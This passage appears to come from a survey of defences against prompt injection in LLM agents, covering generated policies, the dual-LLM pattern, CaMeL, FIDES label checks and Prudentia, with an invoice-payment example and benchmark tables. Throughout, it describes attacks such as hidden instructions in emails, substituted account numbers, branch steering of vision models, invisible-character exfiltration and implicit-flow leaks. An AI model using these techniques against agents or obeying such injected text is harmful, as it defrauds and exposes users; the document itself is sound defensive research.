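Fixed rules have greater drawbacks on AgentDojo's more varied tasks. Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE with a filter, a simple form of generated policy in which a model reads the user's request and selects the tools the agent may use. They tested both with GPT-4o and the same attack, and the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

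| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tools selected by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with a policy based on the origin of data | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

FORGE stopped more attacks, but the filter allowed more work. The filter is much cruder than Conseca or Progent because it ignores the arguments in tool calls, so the comparison doesn't show how well those two systems would have done.

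### Whether a model should draft the rules

Palumbo and colleagues object that even if Conseca enforces a policy perfectly, the policy may not reflect what the user wanted. They therefore keep policy writing out of the running system and accept that FORGE cannot adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Narisetty and colleagues add that a reference monitor is harder to verify when a model has written its policy.

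Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, addresses the risk of a manipulated policy by letting the model that writes the policy read only trusted text. Shi and colleagues consider this insufficient because nothing checks the model's work deterministically, and they make the same criticism of DRIFT, which also adapts its rules during a task. Their system, Progent, uses a solver to compare each update with the existing policy, and requires approval only for updates that widen permissions. But by default Progent accepts the first policy without review, and the solver has no earlier policy to compare it with, so Progent offers no more assurance than Conseca about that first policy.

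Despite their differences, both sides accept that a model should not make the final decision on the most dangerous actions. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to add expert-written rules or user confirmation for high-risk actions such as unlocking a door. Shi and colleagues give handwritten rules priority over the model's.

AgentDojo is a poor test of the points still in dispute. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. It introduces 60 harder tasks that all require this, with an average of 33 tools per task compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. Outside text in these tasks also includes helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, so an agent cannot simply ignore every instruction it finds.

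Progent completed far fewer of these tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of assigning accurate permissions across so many tools. DRIFT, which shares three authors with *AgentDyn*, also became much less useful. Such tasks would probably produce more expansions than the 6% that Shi and colleagues measured. Users would then have to read more approval requests, or refuse them all and leave more work undone.

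The invoice company's agent has few tools and does the same job every day, so the company can avoid most of this trouble and should write the rules itself. A model could still help by drafting a rule that limits a particular payment to the right invoice, provided that the company's "forbid" rules apply first.

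## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text

Conseca keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the rules, but the model that does the work still reads the invoice email before choosing the next tool call. The dual-LLM pattern has a second model, which cannot call tools, read the email, so the model that chooses the tool calls never reads it.

### Two models and a controller

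*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) assumes that nobody can reliably stop a model from following injected instructions, and proposes an assistant designed to be safe anyway. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model processes text from outside and has no tools. Willison expects that the quarantined model could start following injected instructions at any moment.

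Ordinary software called the controller connects the privileged and quarantined models. It runs the tools and stores each result under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model receives only the name. When it outputs an instruction to pass `$VAR1` to the quarantined model or to another tool, the controller substitutes the real text.

The one exception is when the quarantined model sorts an email into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planning model, because a label such as "invoice" cannot contain an instruction.

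Suppose an employee asks the invoice agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Brandt Paper.

| Privileged model's request | Controller's work | What the quarantined model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email from Brandt Paper as `$VAR1` | Fetches the email and stores it | Nothing |
| Find the account number in `$VAR1` | Puts the email into the question and stores the answer as `$VAR2` | The question and the whole email |
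| Find the amount in `$VAR1` | Does the same and stores the answer as `$VAR3` | The question and the whole email |
| Pay `$VAR3` to `$VAR2` | Inserts both values and calls the bank | Nothing |

The privileged model receives the employee's request, the tool descriptions and three variable names. The controller can hold the bank token, so neither model needs it. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward last month's messages, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only output text. That text is stored in `$VAR2`, and the bank rejects it because it is not an account number.

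Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The design also trusts whatever the user enters, including text copied from a hostile web page.

The quarantined model's text can also do harm when the user reads it. A summary might persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website. It might also include a link or an image whose address contains the data, and merely displaying the image would send the data out. Willison therefore bars a model that handles both private and untrusted text from producing outbound links or images.

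### When the extracted value belongs to the attacker

The privileged model's plan for Brandt Paper is correct, and no email can change it. But the account number in `$VAR2` comes from a model that has read the email. An attacker who can influence that model can supply a different account number, and the controller will send the payment there. The privileged model can't detect the change because it receives only the name `$VAR2`. A forged invoice with no hidden instruction would have the same effect.

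Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

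The invoice company's list of approved account numbers would catch most such substitutions, but a general assistant often has to write to people who aren't on any list.

### CaMeL's email example

CaMeL, the DeepMind team's response, keeps the two models but has the privileged one write the whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of Python, before anything untrusted arrives. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The team calls these tags capabilities. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the tags on its arguments against a policy.

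Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting. The program has three statements:

1. `email = get_last_email()` fetches the message. The policy always allows this tool. The interpreter records that `email` may contain a stranger's text.
2. `address = query_quarantined_llm(...)` gives the quarantined model the email and asks for Bob's address. The setting `output_schema=EmailStr` requires an answer in the form of an email address, which excludes a paragraph of instructions but not an attacker's address. The interpreter marks `address` as untrusted because it derives from `email`.
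3. `send_email(...)` uses a subject and body that the privileged model wrote itself, and takes `address` as the recipient. The policy allows this call only if the recipient is trusted.

If the user's policies list the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user before sending. Whether the reminder goes to the attacker then depends on whether the user recognises that the address is wrong.

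The tags allow rules that a check on values alone cannot express. A rule that accepts any account on the supplier list would let an email from Brandt Paper redirect its payment to another listed supplier. With CaMeL, the invoice company could require the account number to come from its own supplier database, and the program would look up the supplier by the name in the employee's request. Only the amount would then come from the email, and the company's 5,000-euro limit would cap the loss from a false amount.

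Splitting the work also helps protect the user's privacy. Extracting an address from an email is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could do the extraction. The company that hosts the larger, privileged model would then receive the user's requests but not the emails.

### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

A June 2026 comparison of defences by Narisetty and colleagues includes the results that CaMeL's developers reported on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that models process and companies bill for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

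Losing seven percentage points is reasonable for this much protection, but nearly tripling the token bill may not be. However, the tests used a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who knows the defence has to find a harmful action that the program and policy already permit, which is probably harder than fooling a detector. Narisetty and colleagues found no systematic, independent test of CaMeL against such an attacker.

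The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users get tired of approval requests. Willison has two decades' experience in application security and still worries about relying on users to think about policies.

CaMeL is not designed to prevent harm that comes only from the text a model writes. A poisoned document can still cause the model to write a misleading summary, and someone may act on it.

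Information can also leak through side channels, meaning through a program's behavior rather than the data it openly sends. The developers demonstrated two such attacks on their own system, one using indirect dependencies between values and the other using errors that an attacker can trigger. They also discuss a timing attack, which their implementation mitigates.

### Leaks that pass the tag check

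In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a proof checker to establish what tags can and cannot stop in small models of dual-LLM agents. Each proof compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but whose quarantined model always answers honestly. The agent fails if an attacker can use it to tell apart two possible values of the user's secret that no input to the reference agent would let the attacker tell apart. An agent can therefore pass even if it discloses information, provided it is supposed to disclose it.

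In the basic case, the agent reads the user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends that reply to the stranger. Without tags, the agent can leak the notes, because a hostile email can make the quarantined model quote them in the reply.

With CaMeL-style tags, the reply counts as private because the notes contributed to it, so the monitor blocks it. Dongol proves that this stops the leak no matter how the quarantined model behaves. But the monitor also blocks the honest reply for the same reason, so this agent can never answer anyone. A designer can avoid the problem by withholding the notes from the quarantined model when a reply doesn't need them.

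Tags on data still miss some leaks. Dongol's next plan sends the stranger a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both digits are public constants, so both pass the tag check. But a hostile email can make the answer depend on the notes, so the stranger can learn something about them from the digit. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this channel by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol did not model that mode.

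A refusal can also leak what the monitor was protecting if the error message shows an outsider the blocked request and its arguments. In Dongol's example, revealing only which tool the monitor refused is harmless. A harness should therefore keep the details of refused calls out of anything an outsider can read.

### The six design patterns of 2025

CaMeL needs a custom interpreter, but a simpler design is enough for many agents. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns, including the dual-LLM pattern. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current language models, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do. Once the agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

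| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Affect the choice, if the text is in the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what those calls contain, such as the body of an email |
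| Map-reduce | A separate model handles each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside data only by name | Falsify an extracted value or a draft |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside data, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program uses, unless a policy catches them |
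| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps that come before the removal |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the map-reduce pattern with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An agent that reads all the files itself could follow an instruction in one of them and send other files to an attacker. In the safer version, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who plants a malicious file can then only get that file treated as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a real one.

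Separating the two models still leaves risks in an email assistant. If the quarantined model drafts a reply and has access to sensitive messages, a hostile email can make it hide their contents in the draft as invisible characters. Even a user who checked the draft carefully would see nothing wrong. The draft could also contain an injection aimed at the colleague who receives it, or at that colleague's own agent.

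### How much may cross the boundary

The map-reduce example is safe because only a yes or no gets through, but other tasks need more information. For a coding agent that has to learn about unfamiliar software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model could turn the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. In a commentary with the same title as their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) doubts that this limit is short enough, since an attacker could fit a destructive command and a reason for running it into one function name.

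*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which the quarantined agent may return only values of certain types, such as numbers, and never free text. This lets the planning agent see and use an answer, which the original pattern allows only for fixed categories. The rule is good for keeping instructions out, but it does not stop false values. For example, an attacker's account number could replace the supplier's, because both are valid numbers.

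*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) measures how much each of two precautions contributes. The test used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| Structured messages only | 14.18% |
| Separate agents with different tool access | 0.31% |
| Both | 0% |

The 0.31% corresponds to two attacks, so separating tool access provided nearly all of the protection. The zero in the last row is less informative because the test again used a fixed set of attacks.

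### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot cover

The privileged model has to plan without knowing what the email contains. That works for most AgentDojo tasks, but not for those in *AgentDyn*, which all require a change of plan. Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on the AgentDyn tasks with four models, and it completed none, even when there was no attack. The undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53.3%. No attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that means little because it completed no tasks.

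*AgentDyn* is an extreme test in the opposite direction from AgentDojo, and everyday work probably falls between them. The invoice agent's job is similar to AgentDojo's tasks, because paying an invoice takes the same steps every time.

A fixed plan can handle some uncertain outcomes. Narisetty and colleagues describe a user who wants the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. A program can include that condition in advance, although the email's content still determines whether an entry is added. A request to follow any instructions in the email is much harder to plan for, because the program would need a branch for every possible instruction. CaMeL has the user approve the action, but an attacker can then try to deceive the user into approving it. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in this area is working out which of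 these tasks can be made secure.

In FIDES, a Microsoft system that also uses a quarantined model, the planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first.

### Agents that work through a screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and they normally look again before each action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that a planner can still do a fair amount without seeing the screen. Their planner writes a program with branches for situations it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined vision model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

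These programs average 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and about half their steps are fallbacks that never run. CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo average 52 lines and about five calls.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They count a task as done if any of five attempts succeeds. By that measure, the isolated agent completed 62 of the 109 tasks that an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed. On the first attempt it completed 31, or 28%. To get the higher figure in practice, a user would need a way to tell which of the five attempts had worked and would have to accept the side effects of the others.

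The isolation prevents an attacker from adding an action to the program, but the attacker can still mislead the vision model so that the program takes a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, the agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Attacks also got past both of the additional checks they tried, which were comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model.

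CaMeL's policies are difficult to apply to clicks on a screen, and Foerster and colleagues left them out. A policy can check a request to send an email to a particular address, but checking a click at a particular point requires information about what is there. The only component that can provide it is the vision model the attacker is trying to deceive.

*Secure-CUA* (2026) tests the same weakness with a task in which the agent has to upvote a forum post. The program describes the button, and the vision model finds it on the screen. The attack aims to make the vision model return the position of a different post's downvote button, so that the agent would downvote that post without any change to the program.

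One response is to check an extracted value before the agent uses it. In the system described in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the planner receives only a handle to an untrusted value and must get the value endorsed (deliberately accepted as trusted) before using it. In one test, a forum thread gave a download address with a small misspelling in the owner's name. The system compared the address with information the model already had about the project and detected the mismatch. Such information is useful for checking well-known software, but it won't include a small supplier's bank details, which the invoice company would have to check against its own records.

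### Chrome's version of the idea

Google has used part of this approach in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an agent whose planning model reads web pages and proposes actions. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. Parker says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design.

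This design reverses the original arrangement. The model that reads untrusted text also chooses the actions, and the isolated model, the critic, can only refuse them. The agent can therefore adapt to whatever a website shows it, which a fixed plan cannot do, but approval depends on a model's judgement. Parker points out that a web page cannot poison the critic directly, but a page that hijacks the planner still influences the proposals that the critic judges.

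Chrome also has checks that don't depend on either model's judgement. When the model generates a web address, code allows it only if it is a known public one, since an invented address could carry private data. The user must confirm before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before Chrome signs in with Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

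## Labelling data and checking the labels before an action

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in May 2025, uses ordinary code to decide whether to allow an action. The model chooses one step at a time, and before each tool call, code checks the labels on the data that led to the call. CaMeL also leaves the decision to code, but it has to settle its program before the agent has read anything. Chrome's agent can change its plan as it reads, but its actions depend partly on a second model's judgement.

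CaMeL's tags and FIDES's labels are both used for information-flow control, a method about fifty years old. It labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and allows only the flows that the labels permit.

### Secrecy, integrity and the join

Dorothy Denning described the basic scheme in 1976. The labels have an order, and data may flow up the order but not down. For example, if public is below secret, a program may copy public text into a secret file but not secret text into a public one. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the lowest label that is at least as high as both. This label is called the join, written ⊔, so public ⊔ secret = secret.

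Kenneth Biba applied the same idea to integrity, meaning trustworthiness, in 1977. Narisetty and colleagues restate his two rules for agents. An agent that reads data below its integrity level drops to that level, and an agent may not act on anything above its level. Once the invoice agent has read a stranger's email, it is only as trustworthy as the stranger, so it may not pay anyone. When labels are ordered by where data may flow, trusted is at the bottom and untrusted at the top, because trusted data may go anywhere and untrusted data may not.

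A label can also list the people who are allowed to read an item, or those who might have written part of it.

| Label | First item | Second item | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted readers | Bank statement: accounts, finance manager, auditor | Invoice: accounts, finance manager, Brandt Paper | Accounts, finance manager |
| Possible writers | Supplier list: accounts, finance manager | Invoice: Brandt Paper | Accounts, finance manager, Brandt Paper |

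The join of two reader lists is their intersection, because only someone who may read both items may read a text based on both. The join of two writer lists is their union, because anyone who wrote part of either item may have influenced the result. Either way, the combined label is at least as restrictive as each original.

These labels can prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer a batch of emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not entitled to see them. After reading both emails, the agent writes a reply whose permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply automatically.

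### One pass through the FIDES loop

In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, each piece of data has a pair of labels, one for integrity and one for confidentiality. The harness keeps the labels and updates them on every pass:

1. The system prompt and the user's request normally start as trusted and public.
2. The harness sends the conversation to the model. The model's output gets the join of all the labels in that conversation, because the harness doesn't know which parts influenced it.
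3. If the model requests a tool call, a policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments. It blocks a call that breaks the policy, and the harness tells the model so.
4. If the call passes, the harness runs it. The result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label.
5. The harness compares the result's label with the conversation's. If adding the result would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.

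The harness can apply the last step to each field separately. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the model might see the amounts and dates but only variable names in place of the descriptions, which the other party may have written.

The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable, as in the dual-LLM pattern. The answer goes into a new variable whose label is the join of the labels involved. Finally, the model can inspect the variable, which puts the contents into the conversation and restricts what the agent may do from then on.

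### The two policies

Let ℓf be the label on the decision to call a tool f, and let ℓ1 to ℓn be the labels on its arguments. T means trusted, and an underscore means that any value will do. The two basic policies that Costa and colleagues give are:

```
Trusted action
    allow f(a1, ..., an) only if  ℓf ⊔ ℓ1 ⊔ ... ⊔ ℓn = (T, _)

Permitted flow
    allow sending a to recipients R only if
    a has the label (_, S)  and  S ⊑ R
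```

The first policy applies to consequential actions such as payments. It requires the decision and every argument to be trusted, because one untrusted part makes the join untrusted. The second policy applies to tools that send data out. S is the set of permitted readers, and S ⊑ R means everyone in R is also in S.

Under the second policy, a prompt injection in an email can still make the agent send a message, but only to people who already have permission to read the message's contents.

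With only the first policy, the agent can release secret data to new readers as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision. Releasing secret data deliberately is called declassification, and a rule that keeps attackers from triggering it is called robust declassification. Companies often want to allow such releases. When the finance manager tells the agent to send a statement to a new auditor, the agent should send it. But the model may pick the wrong auditor from the address book, and the policy will allow that too. Enforcing both policies would stop the mistake, but it would also stop the manager from releasing the statement through the agent.

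### Paying Brandt Paper

Suppose the invoice agent has label checks but no variables, and an employee asks it to pay the latest invoice from Brandt Paper. The agent fetches the email, which is untrusted because it came from outside. Once the email enters the conversation, everything the model writes is untrusted too, including the payment request and both its arguments, so the first policy blocks the payment.

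The policy checks only where the text came from, so no wording can get past it, but it would also block the payment if the invoice were genuine.

FIDES keeps the email in a variable:

| Step | Conversation afterwards | New data |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for the payment | Trusted | The request: trusted |
| The agent fetches the email | Trusted | `email`: untrusted |
| The quarantined model extracts the account number | Trusted | `account`: untrusted |
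| The quarantined model extracts the amount | Trusted | `amount`: untrusted |
| The agent requests a payment of `amount` to `account` | Trusted | The decision to pay: trusted |

The decision to pay is now trusted, because the planning model has seen only the employee's request and some variable names. But the two arguments are still untrusted, so the outcome depends on how the company writes its payment rule.

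FIDES still blocks the payment if every argument must be trusted, as in the first policy. If only the decision to pay must be trusted, FIDES allows a payment to whatever account number the quarantined model returned. Costa and colleagues used this looser rule for bank transfers in their tests. Hiding the email keeps its instructions away from the planning model, but the email's contents may still be false.

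FIDES can also set a different requirement for each argument, which suits the invoice company best. As with CaMeL, the company could then require the account number to come from its own records and allow only the amount to come from the email.

### Letting a yes or no through

The employee might instead ask the agent to pay any invoices in today's email. The planning model needs information about which emails are invoices, so it can't keep everything in variables. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent, because the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the data contains.

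FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a type, such as yes or no. It does this with constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating anything outside a given format. The planning model can then inspect the answer without reading the email.

FIDES includes the data type in the label and ranks types by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer in a payment decision while rejecting untrusted free text. Deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted in this way is called endorsement. A policy could likewise declassify a yes-or-no answer about secret data.

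A single yes-or-no answer is too small to hold an instruction or an account number, but its label records only the type of answer, not how many answers the agent has received. The join of two yes-or-no labels is another yes-or-no label, so the label is the same after twenty questions as after one. With twenty such questions about a secret, an agent could distinguish about a million possible values. A company that declassifies these answers therefore needs to limit how many the agent can get.

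### Attacks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, using GPT-4o for both the planning model and the quarantined model. They assumed that the attacker planting instructions knew the agent's tools. They compared FIDES with a basic agent, a filter that selects tools in advance, and a simpler planner that can pass variables around but cannot read their contents.

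| Planner | Successful injections without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Tools selected by a model | 20 | Not tested |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without policy checks, FIDES was no safer than the much simpler tool filter, because the planning model could inspect a variable containing hostile instructions and follow them. With the checks, even the basic planner resisted every attack, so the protection comes from the checks. The variables mainly let the agent get more work done under those checks.

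These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged not to be real injections. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The benchmark sometimes counted a tool call as a success even though the policy had blocked it, and excluding such cases is reasonable. But the researchers also excluded attacks that only changed the agent's text, such as making it recommend a destination chosen by the attacker. That would be a success for an attacker who wanted to influence a traveller's booking. FIDES isn't designed to prevent this, though an application could use the labels to warn the user that part of an answer came from an untrusted source.

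The zeros also depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which meant that no attack could come through a trusted field. This is a sensible way to test the policy checks, but it doesn't test whether a developer would label the right fields without a list of the attacks.

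Narisetty and colleagues point out that the attacks were also a fixed set, written before FIDES existed. A better test of the bank transfer rule would target the account number that the quarantined model extracts, because the rule ignores that number's label.

### Work that the checks prevent

The next table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack. It includes OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

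| Model and planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

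Adding checks to the basic planner made it nearly useless for Slack, a workplace messaging service, because reading almost any message barred it from further actions. FIDES recovered much of this loss. Averaged over the four settings, it completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the checked basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. But the added security still reduced task completion considerably, from about 84% for an unprotected o1 agent to about 61% for FIDES.

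Travel is an exception because most of its tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted conversation. The basic planner lost nothing there with GPT-4o and only 7 percentage points with o1. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mixed up the variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. o1 made these errors less often.

A better model can't complete every task, because the policy rules some out. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of the banking tasks as data dependent. In many of these, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. That leaves 56.2% of the banking tasks possible under the policy, the same share that FIDES completed with o1. In office work, 95% of the tasks are possible under the policy and FIDES completed 64.5%, so a better model could help a lot. The tests left out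 constrained yes-or-no answers, which would have made some of the data-dependent tasks possible.

Some of the completed tasks were lucky guesses. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts but not the descriptions, decided that a large payment looked suspicious, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had read nothing untrusted. A label check can rule out an attacker's influence on a decision without showing that the agent had enough information to make it.

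### Asking the user to endorse data

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that comparing FIDES with an unprotected agent is unfair, because developers usually have the user approve an agent's consequential actions. They consider the fair comparison to be with an agent that stops for these approvals, so they count the tasks an agent completes without needing any.

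Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES, also comes from Microsoft. Its planning model is given the labels and policies, and must explain its plan before it inspects a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse the variable's contents. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential action. FIDES would have to ask for approval ten times after inspecting the email. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once and then carry out all ten actions.

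The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without any approval.

| Model | Basic planner with checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, the newest model tested, Prudentia completed as many tasks without approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals (72.3%). When approvals were available, Prudentia completed 80.0% of tasks and asked for approval an average of 7.3 times in total across all completed tasks, compared with 41.3 for FIDES. GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES, so the extra planning seems to need a model that reasons well.

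The planning also costs more. In the banking tasks, GPT-4o used an average of about 1,000 input tokens per task with the checked basic planner, 7,700 with FIDES and 22,600 with Prudentia, at a cost of 0.4, 1.5 and 3.9 US cents respectively. This is cheap for a task that would otherwise interrupt an employee, and Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce it.

They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. With the basic agent, between 14.6% and 61.1% of the attacks at least diverted it from its task, depending on the site and the model. Prudentia resisted all of them and never asked for approval. However, the user's tasks were only to comment on a post or upvote it. These are the easiest tasks for a planner that hides untrusted text, because neither requires the agent to know what the post says.

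The approval counts assume that the user would approve legitimate actions and reject malicious ones. Asking less often should help users pay attention, but a mistaken endorsement does more damage than a mistaken approval. Approving a payment permits only that payment, whereas endorsing a hostile email makes all its text trusted, so the labels no longer stop the agent from following any of its instructions. For the invoice agent, approving a payment to a named account is safer than endorsing the email that requested it.

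Kolluri and colleagues decided not to let users declassify data in the same way, because whether to share something private depends on who will receive it and why. They prefer to ask the user about each tool call that would send it. The same reasoning applies to some endorsements, since an employee may trust a supplier's email for an amount but not for an account number.

### What explicit secrecy leaves open

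The confidentiality guarantee that Costa and colleagues give for label checks is called explicit secrecy. Take any part of a run, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any two starting states d1 and d2:

```
if d1 and d2 contain the same public data,
then g(d1) and g(d2) contain the same public data
```

If the agent makes the same tool calls, changing the secret data cannot change anything public. This rules out copying a secret into a public message, for example.

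But a secret can also affect which tool calls the agent makes. Suppose the invoice agent reads the company's confidential bank balance and opens Brandt Paper's public price page only if the balance is low. The policy may treat opening a web page as harmless. The request contains no secret data, but if Brandt Paper monitors visits to the page, it learns something about the company's finances. A leak through the choice or order of actions is called an implicit flow.

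FIDES catches some leaks of this kind. Dongol's proofs included an agent that leaked a secret by sending an outsider a 1 or a 0, both of which counted as public. In FIDES, if the planning model reads the secret before choosing the digit, the digit gets the secret label too, so the second policy blocks the message. The leak remains possible if the policy declassifies yes-or-no answers, or if the outsider can observe a tool call that the policy doesn't check.

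A stronger guarantee, called non-interference, would also rule out implicit flows. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action once the agent might have read a secret. For example, the invoice agent could not pay a supplier under this rule after looking at a bank statement. FIDES therefore does not rule out implicit flows, and neither does TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones.

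The guarantee also does not cover timing. If the agent takes a minute longer to answer suppliers on a confidential watch list, a supplier can work out from the delay whether it is on the list. The size of network messages can also reveal information.

Untrusted data can also influence an agent indirectly. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add a colleague, Alice, to it. FIDES hides the channel names and messages in variables, but the planning model can still count the variables. It adds Alice to the channel with the fewest messages, and the conversation is still labelled trusted. Someone who posts in these channels can change the counts and so change which channel Alice joins. That is harmless in this task, but an agent that chose a supplier by its number of reviews would have the same weakness.

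### Who assigns the first labels

The harness can calculate every later label, but someone has to choose the first ones. If an email starts with the wrong label, the joins and policy checks will carry the error through the whole run. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they compared specifies initial labelling well enough.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers can use FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The developer writes a label into the code of each tool that fetches data. If a tool has no label, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, the least restrictive label.

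This default could easily expose the invoice company to an attack. Suppose the company labels emails as untrusted, then someone adds a tool that reads a shared folder where the accounts staff save attachments, without labelling the tool. A hostile invoice from that folder then counts as trusted text, and the agent may act on its instructions. Nothing looks wrong, because the checks still run and the payments go through. Microsoft says there is room for a stricter default and asks developers whether they want one. For an agent that can spend money, unlabelled data should count as untrusted and secret. A missing label would then cause a refused payment, and somebody would notice and add the label.

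Labels can also be too coarse. In the announcement's main example, an agent sorts bug reports in a public GitHub repository and has a tool for reading source files, so that it can quote relevant code in its comments. The developer labels everything this tool returns as private and allows only public data in comments. This stops a hostile bug report from getting a secrets file published, but it also stops the agent from quoting public source code without somebody's approval. A label that depended on the file would avoid this.

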